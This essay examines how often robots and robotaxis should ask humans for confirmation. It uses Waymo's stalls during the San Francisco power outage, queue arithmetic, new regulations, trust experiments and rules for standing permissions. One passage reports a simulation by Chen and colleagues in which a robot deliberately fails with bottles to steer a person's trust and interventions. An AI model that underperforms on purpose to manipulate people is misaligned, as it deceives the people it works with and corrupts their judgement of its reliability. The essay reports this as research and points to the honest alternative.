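| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that traffic jams and other drivers caused some of these stops, and that only an expert review could show whether a car had needed the help.

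The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

At a state conference in January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the figures three weeks later. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the company said at a city hearing in March that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same number for a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 cars per person.

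CBS News also cites 63 reported cases of cars that stopped in intersections to wait for human commands. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the 63 as cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. SFCTA's description fits Waymo's filing better. According to the filing, over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 retrievals, and some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. The number of cars that waited at an intersection for an answer could be much higher or lower.

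### Lost connections as another explanation

Waymo blames the backlog on the number of requests. CBS News instead reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the network may have failed, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have managed its queue of requests badly.

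A complete loss of contact can't explain a surge of requests, because the requests have to reach the staff. But the network could have failed on some streets while requests from other streets piled up, and a slow connection could have made each answer take longer. Waymo didn't mention the network when it answered the commission about the causes, so it's unclear how much the network contributed.

The two explanations have different remedies. More staff would have shortened a backlog but would not have helped a car without a connection, which needs a fallback action it can carry out alone.

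### How the queue grows

Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds. Each person can handle two requests a minute, so 70 people can handle 140. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait 600/140 minutes, or about 4 minutes and 17 seconds.

Delays continue after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the staff can reduce the queue by only 40 a minute, so they need another 15 minutes to clear it.

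When requests queue, each one also delays those behind it. It occupies the staff as a whole for 30/70 of a second, about 0.43 seconds, so one unnecessary question with 600 requests behind it adds 257 seconds of waiting in total. A designer who considers only a single robot will miss this delay, and a question worth asking with ten cars on the road may not be worth asking with a thousand.

The assumed figures show how a backlog forms, but they probably don't describe what happened in San Francisco. If half of the 7,000 crossings had happened in one hour and each had needed a confirmation, the cars would have sent only 58 requests a minute. Seventy people would have fallen behind only if each answer took more than 72 seconds. Answers may have taken that long in such confused traffic, most of the 70 may have been busy with other cities, or the cars may have sent more than one request per crossing.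 Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or the time per answer, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to say how often their staff help the cars.

### Requests with a common cause

A company that plans its staffing from averages could easily think that 70 people are plenty. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask once every half hour for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or an odd road sign. They would make 100 requests a minute on average. Because the reasons are unrelated, busy moments for some cars coincide with quiet ones for others, so the total has a standard deviation of only about 10 and would exceed 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000.

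A power cut gives many cars the same reason to request confirmation at the same time. Suppose it affects 600 of the 3,000 cars, and each of them now sends a request every five minutes. They send 120 requests a minute and the other 2,400 cars still send 80, so the total is 200, double the usual 100. Years of records from ordinary days would not have shown that a problem affecting a fifth of the fleet could double the load.

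If the staff answer requests in order of arrival, cars in places that still have power are delayed too. A waiting car doesn't send another request, so with a fixed fleet the queue would eventually level off at about 450 requests, with a wait of just over three minutes. About half of the waiting cars would be outside the outage area.

The same thing could happen in an office. Suppose 40 robots clear tables in a large building, and five people at a central desk answer their questions about loose papers, again taking 30 seconds each. If every robot finds six stacks in half an hour, the desk receives 8 requests a minute and can handle 10. Then a fire alarm empties the building, people leave their papers behind, and every robot finds 20 stacks. The desk receives 800 requests in half an hour and answers 300. The last of the remaining 500 will wait 50 minutes. The queue keeps growing here instead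 of leveling off as it does with cars, because a well-designed office robot clears other tables while it waits and finds more papers to ask about.

Hiring for the worst case is expensive. To handle 200 requests a minute, Waymo would need 100 people in this example, and half of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. If the power cut affected 1,200 cars, Waymo would need 150 people. Extra staff are more practical if they normally do other work and can switch over in an emergency. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked Waymo for this kind of flexible workforce. It also reports that Waymo's remote staff are in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, so a local disaster is unlikely to stop all of them from working at once.

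### One answer for many robots

When hundreds of robots ask because of the same condition, one person can deal with it and send the answer to all of them. Since the December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo has built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that product director Chinmay Jain told a hearing that once a region is marked, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance."

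In the example with 600 affected cars, such a message would cut requests from 200 a minute to 80. Even if the affected cars still asked at one dark signal in three, the total would be 120 a minute, which 70 people could handle.

The message has to go out early. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. In the example, if the alert came after two minutes, 120 requests would be waiting instead of 600. But Waymo detected the first dark signals around noon, five hours before requests surged. An alert based on the number of dark signals the cars detect could come before a queue forms.

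The message is a standing permission for one area and should expire when the power returns. A mistake in it affects every car. A dispatcher may know that a district has no power but not that a police officer is directing traffic at a particular corner, as officers did at some intersections that day. The message should therefore cover only what applies to all the cars, which is whether the signals are dark because of a power cut. Each car still has to check its own intersection and should ask if it finds anything else unusual.

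In the office, the building's manager could answer all 800 requests by telling all 40 robots to leave papers alone until people return. Telling them to clear all the papers would be riskier, because the manager doesn't know which ones people still need.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. That explanation is reasonable, because requests become a greater burden when many cars share the same staff. Judging the change also requires knowing how many bad crossings the checks prevented, but Waymo's public accounts don't include how often staff answered "no".

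In November 2026, Waymo recalled its driving software over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that the officer had waved the car to a stop and that it moved off when the intersection looked clear. Neither account mentions confirmation requests or the earlier change made after the power cut, so they give no reason to link the collision to the cars asking for confirmation less often.

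### Deciding whom to answer first

If staff answer cars in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance can wait behind cars parked at the kerb. Suppose 30 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking emergency vehicles or buses. If staff answer these first, the last of the 30 waits about 13 seconds, and each of the others waits at most 13 seconds longer than it would in order of arrival.

Some cars also hold up others. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the jams, and he points out that staff may have to free particular cars first. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports the same problem from a firefighters' union leader, who said that if the first car in a line can't work out what to do, the ones behind it get stuck too. A system that handles every car separately can't identify when one answer would free several cars.

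A car often can't detect how much harm it does by waiting. The ambulance crew knew a car was in their way, but they had to report it through a hotline that the same power cut had overloaded. A company therefore needs to keep some people free to answer the hotline, and to let them move a car to the front of the queue. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since introduced a form of triage and given its hotline staff more training, but that Waymo didn't say at the hearing when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

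### A limit on waiting and a safe fallback

Waymo's cars waited until somebody answered, which is often unsafe in the middle of an intersection. Every request should have a time limit, after which the robot carries out its fallback action.

The system can estimate the wait as soon as a request arrives. If staff answer 140 requests a minute, a car with 280 requests ahead of it will wait two minutes. If the car can wait only one minute, it should start its fallback immediately instead of standing still for that minute. It should also withdraw the request so that staff don't spend time answering it needlessly.

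The safe fallback depends on the robot's situation. The office robot can leave the papers on the table, which loses the 32 seconds that asking would have been worth but blocks nobody. A robot already holding a full mug has to put it down first. A car can't just stop where it is, so it usually enters a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which a crash is unlikely, typically by pulling over.

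Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars do this when the cars can't reach staff in time. Smith argues that pausing in an active lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, should not count. He says a car that does so arguably belongs at level 3 on the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system operates on its own. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, said the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blamed regulators for requiring one.

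A car that has already entered an intersection or stopped in a queue of traffic may be unable to reach the kerb. It would do better to ask earlier, while it can still turn off or park. This should often be possible during a power cut, because if one signal is dark, the next probably is too.

If no one answers, the car could also cross as it would at any four-way stop. The request would then be a notice, and the designer would need good evidence that crossing without an answer is safe. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo hasn't said how many were made without a confirmation.

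### What critics asked for and what regulators did

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said in a Reuters report republished by the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure there are backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University also want extra permit conditions for large fleets. Koopman called the December jams an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, and warned that an earthquake would be worse. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size.

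Senator Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. It criticizes Waymo for using staff overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce and need only a local driving licence. It also objects that messages between these workers and the cars take 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for workers in the United States, but a tenth of a second hardly matters to a car that is stopped and waiting minutes for an answer. The quality of the answers matters more. The report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for remote workers' location, qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report on their operations.

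California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that set training and licensing standards for remote assistants. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The department can now also restrict a company's fleet size or area. Previously, its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke the permit. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

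The rules' 30-second limit covers hotline calls from emergency officials. Neither the department's announcement nor California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) mentions a limit for answering the cars themselves. But companies must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition. They must also report when a car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, and whether several did so at once.

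That last requirement should reveal common causes, but it applies only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. On 20 December, at least 1,530 of the 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so the requirement would not have covered them. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential, and the city has asked for access to them.

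On 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show. KQED doesn't report whether the cars were waiting for human answers. The traffic lights weren't the problem this time, so a message about dark signals would not have helped. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove, before deployment, that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic during major events.

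## Weighing delay now against trust and safety later

Waymo says it added its confirmation checks out of caution while its fleet was new, and has since begun to cut them back. An office with a new robot will face a similar decision. The rule for a single action compares the time a question takes with the loss it prevents that day, but some benefits of asking come later. The robot learns what people want, people learn how far they can rely on it, and the office avoids serious mistakes while nobody knows how often the robot makes them. These benefits shrink as the robot gets more answers, so it should ask most when it is new, and its designer needs a rule for when it should stop asking.

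### What one answer can teach

Under the single-action rule, the robot leaves the half-full mug alone, because asking loses 11 seconds on average. This calculation assumes the answer is useless for later mugs. Suppose instead that the 30% chance of a mistake comes from differences between people, so that 70% of owners always want their mugs cleared and 30% never do. The robot doesn't know which kind of owner it has, and it will come across 50 of her mugs.

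| Policy for one owner's 50 mugs | Average value |
|---|---|
| Leave every mug | 0 s |
| Ask about every mug | −550 s |
| Ask once and apply the answer to all 50 | 675 s |
| Clear mugs until she objects, after the first mistake | 664 s |
| Clear mugs until she objects, after ten mistakes | 340 s |

Clearing 50 mugs saves a willing owner 20 seconds per mug, or 1,000 seconds in total. Since 70% of owners are willing, the average saving is 700 seconds. Asking once reduces this by 25 seconds. Clearing without asking reduces it by 36 seconds on average, because each mistake with the 30% of owners who mind loses 120 seconds. Asking once is better than leaving the mugs if the robot expects at least two from the same owner.

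If the owner objects straight away, asking is only 11 seconds better than trying, because the robot learns as much from the mistake as from an answer. If she objects only after ten mistakes, asking is 335 seconds better. In general:

advantage of asking first = (chance that the owner doesn't want the action × mistakes before she objects × loss per mistake) − cost of asking

Asking is most useful when people notice mistakes late or can't undo them. Someone who reaches for her coffee notices at once that it's gone, but she may not miss her meeting notes for weeks, and the robot will keep throwing papers away in the meantime. Suppose 5% of owners never want their papers cleared, and the robot will find 50 stacks from each owner. Asking each owner once is worth 2,825 seconds on average. Clearing the papers without asking is worth 2,670 seconds if those who object do so after the first mistake,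 and 1,050 if they do so after the tenth.

By the same formula, the robot should act without asking if it only pushes the mug to the end of the desk and the owner can put it back in ten seconds. Mistakes then subtract 3 seconds on average, while a question subtracts 25. Owners also benefit when mistakes are easier to notice. If a daily list of what the robot took led owners to object after one mistake instead of ten, it would save 324 seconds per owner, enough to justify about six seconds of reading per mug.

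The learning gain depends on how well one answer predicts the next case. If a willing owner is still using 10% of her mugs when the robot finds them, asking once is worth only 185 seconds. If she is still using more than one in seven, the robot should leave her mugs alone even after a "yes". Asking a visitor who leaves one mug and never returns teaches the robot nothing it can use later.

A careless answer also does more damage when it covers 50 mugs. If a fifth of the owners who don't want their mugs cleared say "yes" without thinking and never object afterwards, the value of asking once falls from 675 seconds to 315. A robot should therefore choose a better moment and clearer wording for a question that will settle many later cases than for a question about one mug.

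### Choosing the order of actions to build trust

People's willingness to let a robot act also depends on what they have seen it do. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built this into the planning of a robot arm that clears a table. The table held three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and take the object. The team scored points for each result:

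| Result | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust directly, so it plans with probabilities, as CommPlan did in the kitchen experiment. It assigns one to each level of trust from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after a success and fell after a failure, and it fell further if it had been high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or dropped slightly.

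A second part of the model predicts whether the person will step in. Trust determines b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a given object, and then:

chance of letting the robot continue = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

v = b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure

Suppose the person thinks the robot has a 50% chance of success. For a bottle, v is 0.5, and the person lets the robot continue 62% of the time. For the glass, v is −3, and the person lets it continue only 5% of the time. If the person's estimate of success with the glass rises to 90%, they let the robot continue 86% of the time. The robot can therefore build trust with the bottles, where a failure has no penalty, before it tries the glass.

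In the experiments, a planner that ignored trust started with the glass because it was the most valuable object. The trust-aware planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The robot never failed under either planner, so the team lost points needlessly whenever someone stepped in.

| | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interventions for the can | 54% | 100% |
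| Fewer interventions for the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Difference in total points | p = 0.006 | p = 0.004 |

Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups. An early success raised trust more than a late one, which helped offset the extra interventions when the robot began with the glass. The trust-aware planner did better because people trusted the robot by the time it reached for the glass. The model predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had more parameters. The evidence for starting with low-risk objects is therefore stronger than for the model's details.

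An office robot could likewise spend its first weeks on paper cups, but clearing 200 cups correctly is almost no evidence that it can tell whether somebody still needs her papers. Success with bottles is at least some evidence that a robot can also grip a glass. People who trust the robot because of the cups may also read its questions about papers less carefully. If they caught 90% of its mistakes instead of all of them, the value of asking about a stack would fall from 32 seconds to 14.

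Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that fails with the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it continue with the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. When the researchers allowed the simulated robot to fail on purpose, it first reached for the can to gauge the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would step in at the glass.

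This plan averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust (p < 0.001). The robot arm in the study couldn't speak, but an office robot could say that it often drops glasses and ask the person to take this one, which would be more honest and avoid damaging the bottles.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) later used a similar model to plan a robot's movements. In this model, people may take over when their trust is low.

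### Whether asking raises trust

Chen and colleagues' robot never asked for permission, so their results can't show whether asking builds trust. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing this in *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue*. They showed 163 people one of five versions of an interactive video series about a household robot. In four versions, the robot responded to a shopping trip, for example, by waiting, remarking on the groceries, asking "Do you want me to put them away for you?", or announcing that it would put them away and starting unless the person stopped it. In the fifth, it switched between these behaviours according to what the researchers thought people would expect.

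In one scene the robot found a newspaper the person had said he hadn't finished, and in another an empty bottle. Trust is on a seven-point scale. The first column shows each group's final trust minus its general trust in automated systems, and the second adds that baseline back.

| What the robot did | Trust minus baseline | Trust | Robot cleared the newspaper | Robot cleared the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
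| Waited for a request | 0.15 | 5.12 | 65% | 81% |
| Remarked on the situation | 0.12 | 5.22 | 41% | 81% |
| Asked first | 0.11 | 5.37 | 23% | 77% |
| Acted unless stopped | −0.22 | 4.79 | 20% | 88% |
| Varied with the situation | 0.43 | 5.26 | 54% | 93% |

The robot that acted unless stopped had the lowest trust score on both measures. An overall test found a difference between the groups (p = 0.047), but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Kraus and colleagues favour the robot that varied its behaviour, but it scored highest only after baseline trust was subtracted. Without that subtraction, trust was slightly higher in the group whose robot asked before acting.

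The newspaper scene gives a rough estimate of how often asking prevents an unwanted action. When the robot asked, 77% of people refused, a little below the 82% needed to make asking about papers worthwhile. But when the robot waited, 65% told it to clear the newspaper away, so many of those who refused may not have minded if it had done so without asking. Participants were also playing a part in a video, and nobody lost a real newspaper.

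*The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 42 people planned craft projects with help from a small humanoid robot. The robot either waited, offered advice, made a suggestion for them to confirm, or made the choice itself. People rated the robot that offered advice as more competent (p = 0.028) and more reliable (p = 0.020) than the one that chose for them. On the easier project, they also rated it as more competent than the robot that waited. The robot that made a suggestion for people to confirm was closest to one that asks for confirmation, and it didn't differ significantly from the robot that chose for them. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, which had only 10 or 11 people each.

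Kraus, Schiller and colleagues (2020), in *Was that successful?*, tested questions from a software assistant while 26 people built a key rack. When a sensor in the drill showed that someone had been drilling, the assistant asked whether it had gone well. Trust rose significantly among the 12 people who got such questions but not among the 14 who didn't. This is weak evidence that the questions increased trust, because the two groups' final ratings didn't differ significantly. The starting ratings were also of trust in automated systems in general, so they aren't directly comparable with the final ones.

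These results give little reason to think that asking raises trust, and no clear sign that it makes a robot seem incompetent. The students in the walking experiment by Mannem and colleagues rated a robot as less helpful when it asked questions, but its questions had no effect on what it did. All of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours. A robot that asks about the same kind of cup every day for a month probably seems unable to learn, but an office would have to test that itself.

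### Mistakes that don't look like mistakes

Trust also depends on which failures people notice. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet two dollars on the robot or on a coin toss and said how confident they were. The bet and the confidence rating were combined into a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to 5 (sure of the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after one failure.

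| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to pick up the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 |

The evidence that the types of failure differ is fairly weak, because the result just misses significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068). Still, the pattern is a concern for offices, because confirmation mostly prevents a robot from smoothly doing the wrong thing, the kind of mistake that hurt its reputation least. Of the people who saw the robot throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. People could therefore keep trusting a robot that throws away their belongings.

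The effect of freezing suggests that asking could make a robot look worse, because a robot that has stopped to wait for an answer looks much like one that has broken down. The office robot waits 50 seconds. One of the drivers in the study by Fong and colleagues was puzzled by this kind of stop. Nobody in the betting experiment saw a robot waiting for an answer, but showing that the robot is waiting, with a light or a sentence on a screen, would be an easy precaution.

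People also forgave quickly. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of all participants bet on it rather than a coin, with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. That bet is sensible even for someone who has seen one failure and two successes, but it is a poor reason to let the robot clear papers without asking, which requires it to be right more than 99.3% of the time.

### More trust and warranted trust

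Trust is warranted when people expect the robot to be right, for a given kind of action, about as often as it is. A designer who measures only whether trust goes up can't tell whether it has become more accurate. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a small robot that ran without a hidden operator. One version answered questions and made brief check-ins. The other also encouraged people, acknowledged their frustration and offered help before they asked.

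Among the 24 people who could hold a conversation with the robot, average trust was 67 out of 100 with the encouraging version and 39 with the plain one (p = 0.004). They got 66% of the tasks right with the encouraging version and 60% with the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The extra trust may have been partly deserved, because the researchers judged 84% of the encouraging robot's turns to be helpful, compared with 68% of the plain one's. The difference in trust was much smaller and less certain when the researchers included five people whose speech the robot mostly failed to understand.

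A robot that takes the initiative more often doesn't necessarily help more. Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, put pairs of people in an escape room with a humanoid robot. The success rate was 71% when the robot contributed unprompted and 93% when it spoke only if addressed, although the paper reports this difference only as a description of its sample.

To check whether trust is warranted, an office can ask people how many mistakes they expect the robot to make the next 100 times it clears papers, and compare their answers with the record. If people expect one mistake and the robot makes five, they trust it too much. The office can also use bets like those in the experiment by Violette and colleagues, but the alternative to betting on the robot should have better odds than a coin flip. Someone who would rather bet on the robot than on a lottery with a 95% chance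 of winning apparently believes the robot is right more than 95% of the time.

*Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for including trust in a dialogue system's learning reward. This could reward a robot that asks permission for charm as much as for reliability, and in Chen and colleagues' simulation the plan that maximized trust scored worse. It seems safer to count the effects of trust. People guard their mugs and refuse actions they want when they trust the robot too little, and they miss its mistakes when they trust it too much. An evaluator can measure both effects in units of seconds and include them in the decision rule.

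### Ending requests one class at a time

The office needs a rule based on the robot's record for when to stop its requests, because a feeling that the robot has been doing well is a poor reason to stop them. If each action independently has a probability p of being a mistake, the chance of no mistakes in n actions is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n actions without a mistake, the office can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 actions without a mistake, which is 50 rounds if all 60 objects in a round belong to the same class.

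How low the rate has to be depends on the stakes. Clearing without asking is better than asking a perfect reviewer when p is below the cost of asking divided by the loss, so the number of error-free actions needed is 3 × loss / cost of asking. With a cost of 25 seconds:

| Loss from one mistake | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free actions needed | Rounds, if each has 6 such objects |
|---|---|---|---|
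| 1 hour | 0.7% | 432 | 72 |
| About 7 hours | 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 |
| 10 hours | 0.07% | 4,320 | 720 |

At two rounds a day, 72 rounds take about seven working weeks and 500 take a year. For paper cups, where the choice is between clearing and leaving, the robot only needs to show that its mistake rate is below 14%. Twenty cups without a mistake are enough to show this, and they take less than half a round.

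A designer could proceed as follows:

1. Define the class by object, place and destination, such as "paper cups from shared tables to the recycling bin". Mistakes within a class should have similar causes and similar losses.
2. Work out the acceptable error rate and the number of actions, and fix that number in advance.
3. Check each of those actions with somebody who knows whether it was wanted.
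4. If there were no mistakes, get permission for the whole class from the person entitled to give it, and stop asking.
5. Keep checking a small random sample.

The number of test actions has to stay fixed because extending the test after a mistake makes it easier to pass. With one mistake in n actions, the upper bound on the mistake rate is about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 actions. But if the office accepts either no mistakes in 3,000 actions or one in 4,700, a robot whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Good robots also often fail the test, since one that averages a mistake every 3,000 actions has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 without any.

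The bound assumes that actions are independent, and many aren't. If six stacks come from one meeting, and its organiser needs all of them or none, they count as one case. Forty robots could record 2,400 actions in a single round, but all of those actions would happen on the same day, in the same building and with the same software.

It also assumes that somebody notices every mistake. If reviewers catch only a share q of the mistakes, the bound rises to 3/(q × n). With a catch rate of 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, 3,000 approvals in a row show only that the error rate is below about 0.7%. Silence is even weaker evidence when it comes from people who were never asked. The office therefore needs to measure the catch rate first.

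An office that already knows something about its robot's error rate can test fewer cases, if it is willing to rely on that knowledge. Suppose the error rate for papers is either 5% or 0.1%, and both seem equally likely at first. After 40 stacks without a mistake, the expected error rate drops below the 0.7% limit, and the robot can stop asking. The test is this short because the office has ruled out every rate in between, such as 1%, which 40 stacks could hardly distinguish from 0.1%.

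Collecting the record also takes people's time: three hours for the 432 questions about papers, and nearly 21 for 3,000. It would take less of their time to have the robot move papers to a labelled tray, keep them there for a week and count how many stacks people fetch back. The office may never need the robot to do more than that.

### Standing permissions

Even a robot with a good record needs standing permission to act without confirmation each time. It should ask for that permission explicitly, because a "yes" to "May I clear this mug?" covers only that mug. A better question would be "May I clear the mugs on your desk every evening until the end of March?" This specifies the object, place, time and expiry date, and the owner can narrow any of them.

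People can only give permission for things they have authority over, so even the facilities manager can't decide about a visitor's bag. The permission should also cover only the class of object in the robot's record, because a record of handling 3,000 paper cups isn't evidence about china ones. Designers should expect people to give permissions that are too broad, as many users of Claude Code did. The robot can help limit this by offering a narrow permission as the default and by leaving papers, private rooms and physical contact out of any general "yes".

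Permissions go out of date because people change their minds or move desks. If the owner would object to the first unwanted clearing, a renewal date doesn't help much, since that clearing will probably come before the renewal. Expiry matters when mistakes go unreported. Suppose 2% of owners change their minds each month, each later clearing is then a mistake that nobody reports, and the robot finds 20 mugs a month on a desk. The best interval between renewals balances the cost of asking against the losses that build up in between:

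interval in months = √(2 × cost of asking / (monthly chance of a change × actions per month × loss per mistake))

For the mugs, this is the square root of 50/48, or about one month. For an owner who leaves four stacks of papers a month, it is about 12 days. The robot would have to ask again after about every second stack, so a standing permission would avoid only about half of the questions.

The owner should be able to withdraw a permission as easily as she gave it, for example by saying "leave my mugs alone" or tapping an entry on the robot's daily list. The robot should comply at once, without asking her to confirm.

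### When requests should return

After a robot stops asking for routine confirmation, checking a sample of its actions catches problems slowly. Suppose the robot checks one stack of papers in 20 with the owner, and its error rate rises to 5% after a software update. On average, it takes 20 checks to find a mistake. By then, if nobody has complained, the robot has cleared 400 stacks and made 20 mistakes, which is 20 hours of lost work. Checking every second stack would reduce this to two mistakes, but it would bring back half of the questions.

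Where a mistake would be serious, the robot should start asking for confirmation again as soon as conditions change. Its past record becomes less relevant after new software, a new gripper or camera, a move to another floor, a new team, or an unusual event such as a fire alarm. The robot can't detect all of these changes, so whoever installs the update or plans the move should have to reset the affected permissions.

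How a robot responds to a mistake should depend on the stakes and the cause. If it takes a cup somebody was still using, it can carry on clearing other people's cups. If it throws away a contract, it should ask about all papers again until someone finds out why. If the camera mistook the contract for a printout, every class that relies on the same camera needs checking, including those with a perfect record. If the owner had changed her mind, only her permission needs to end.
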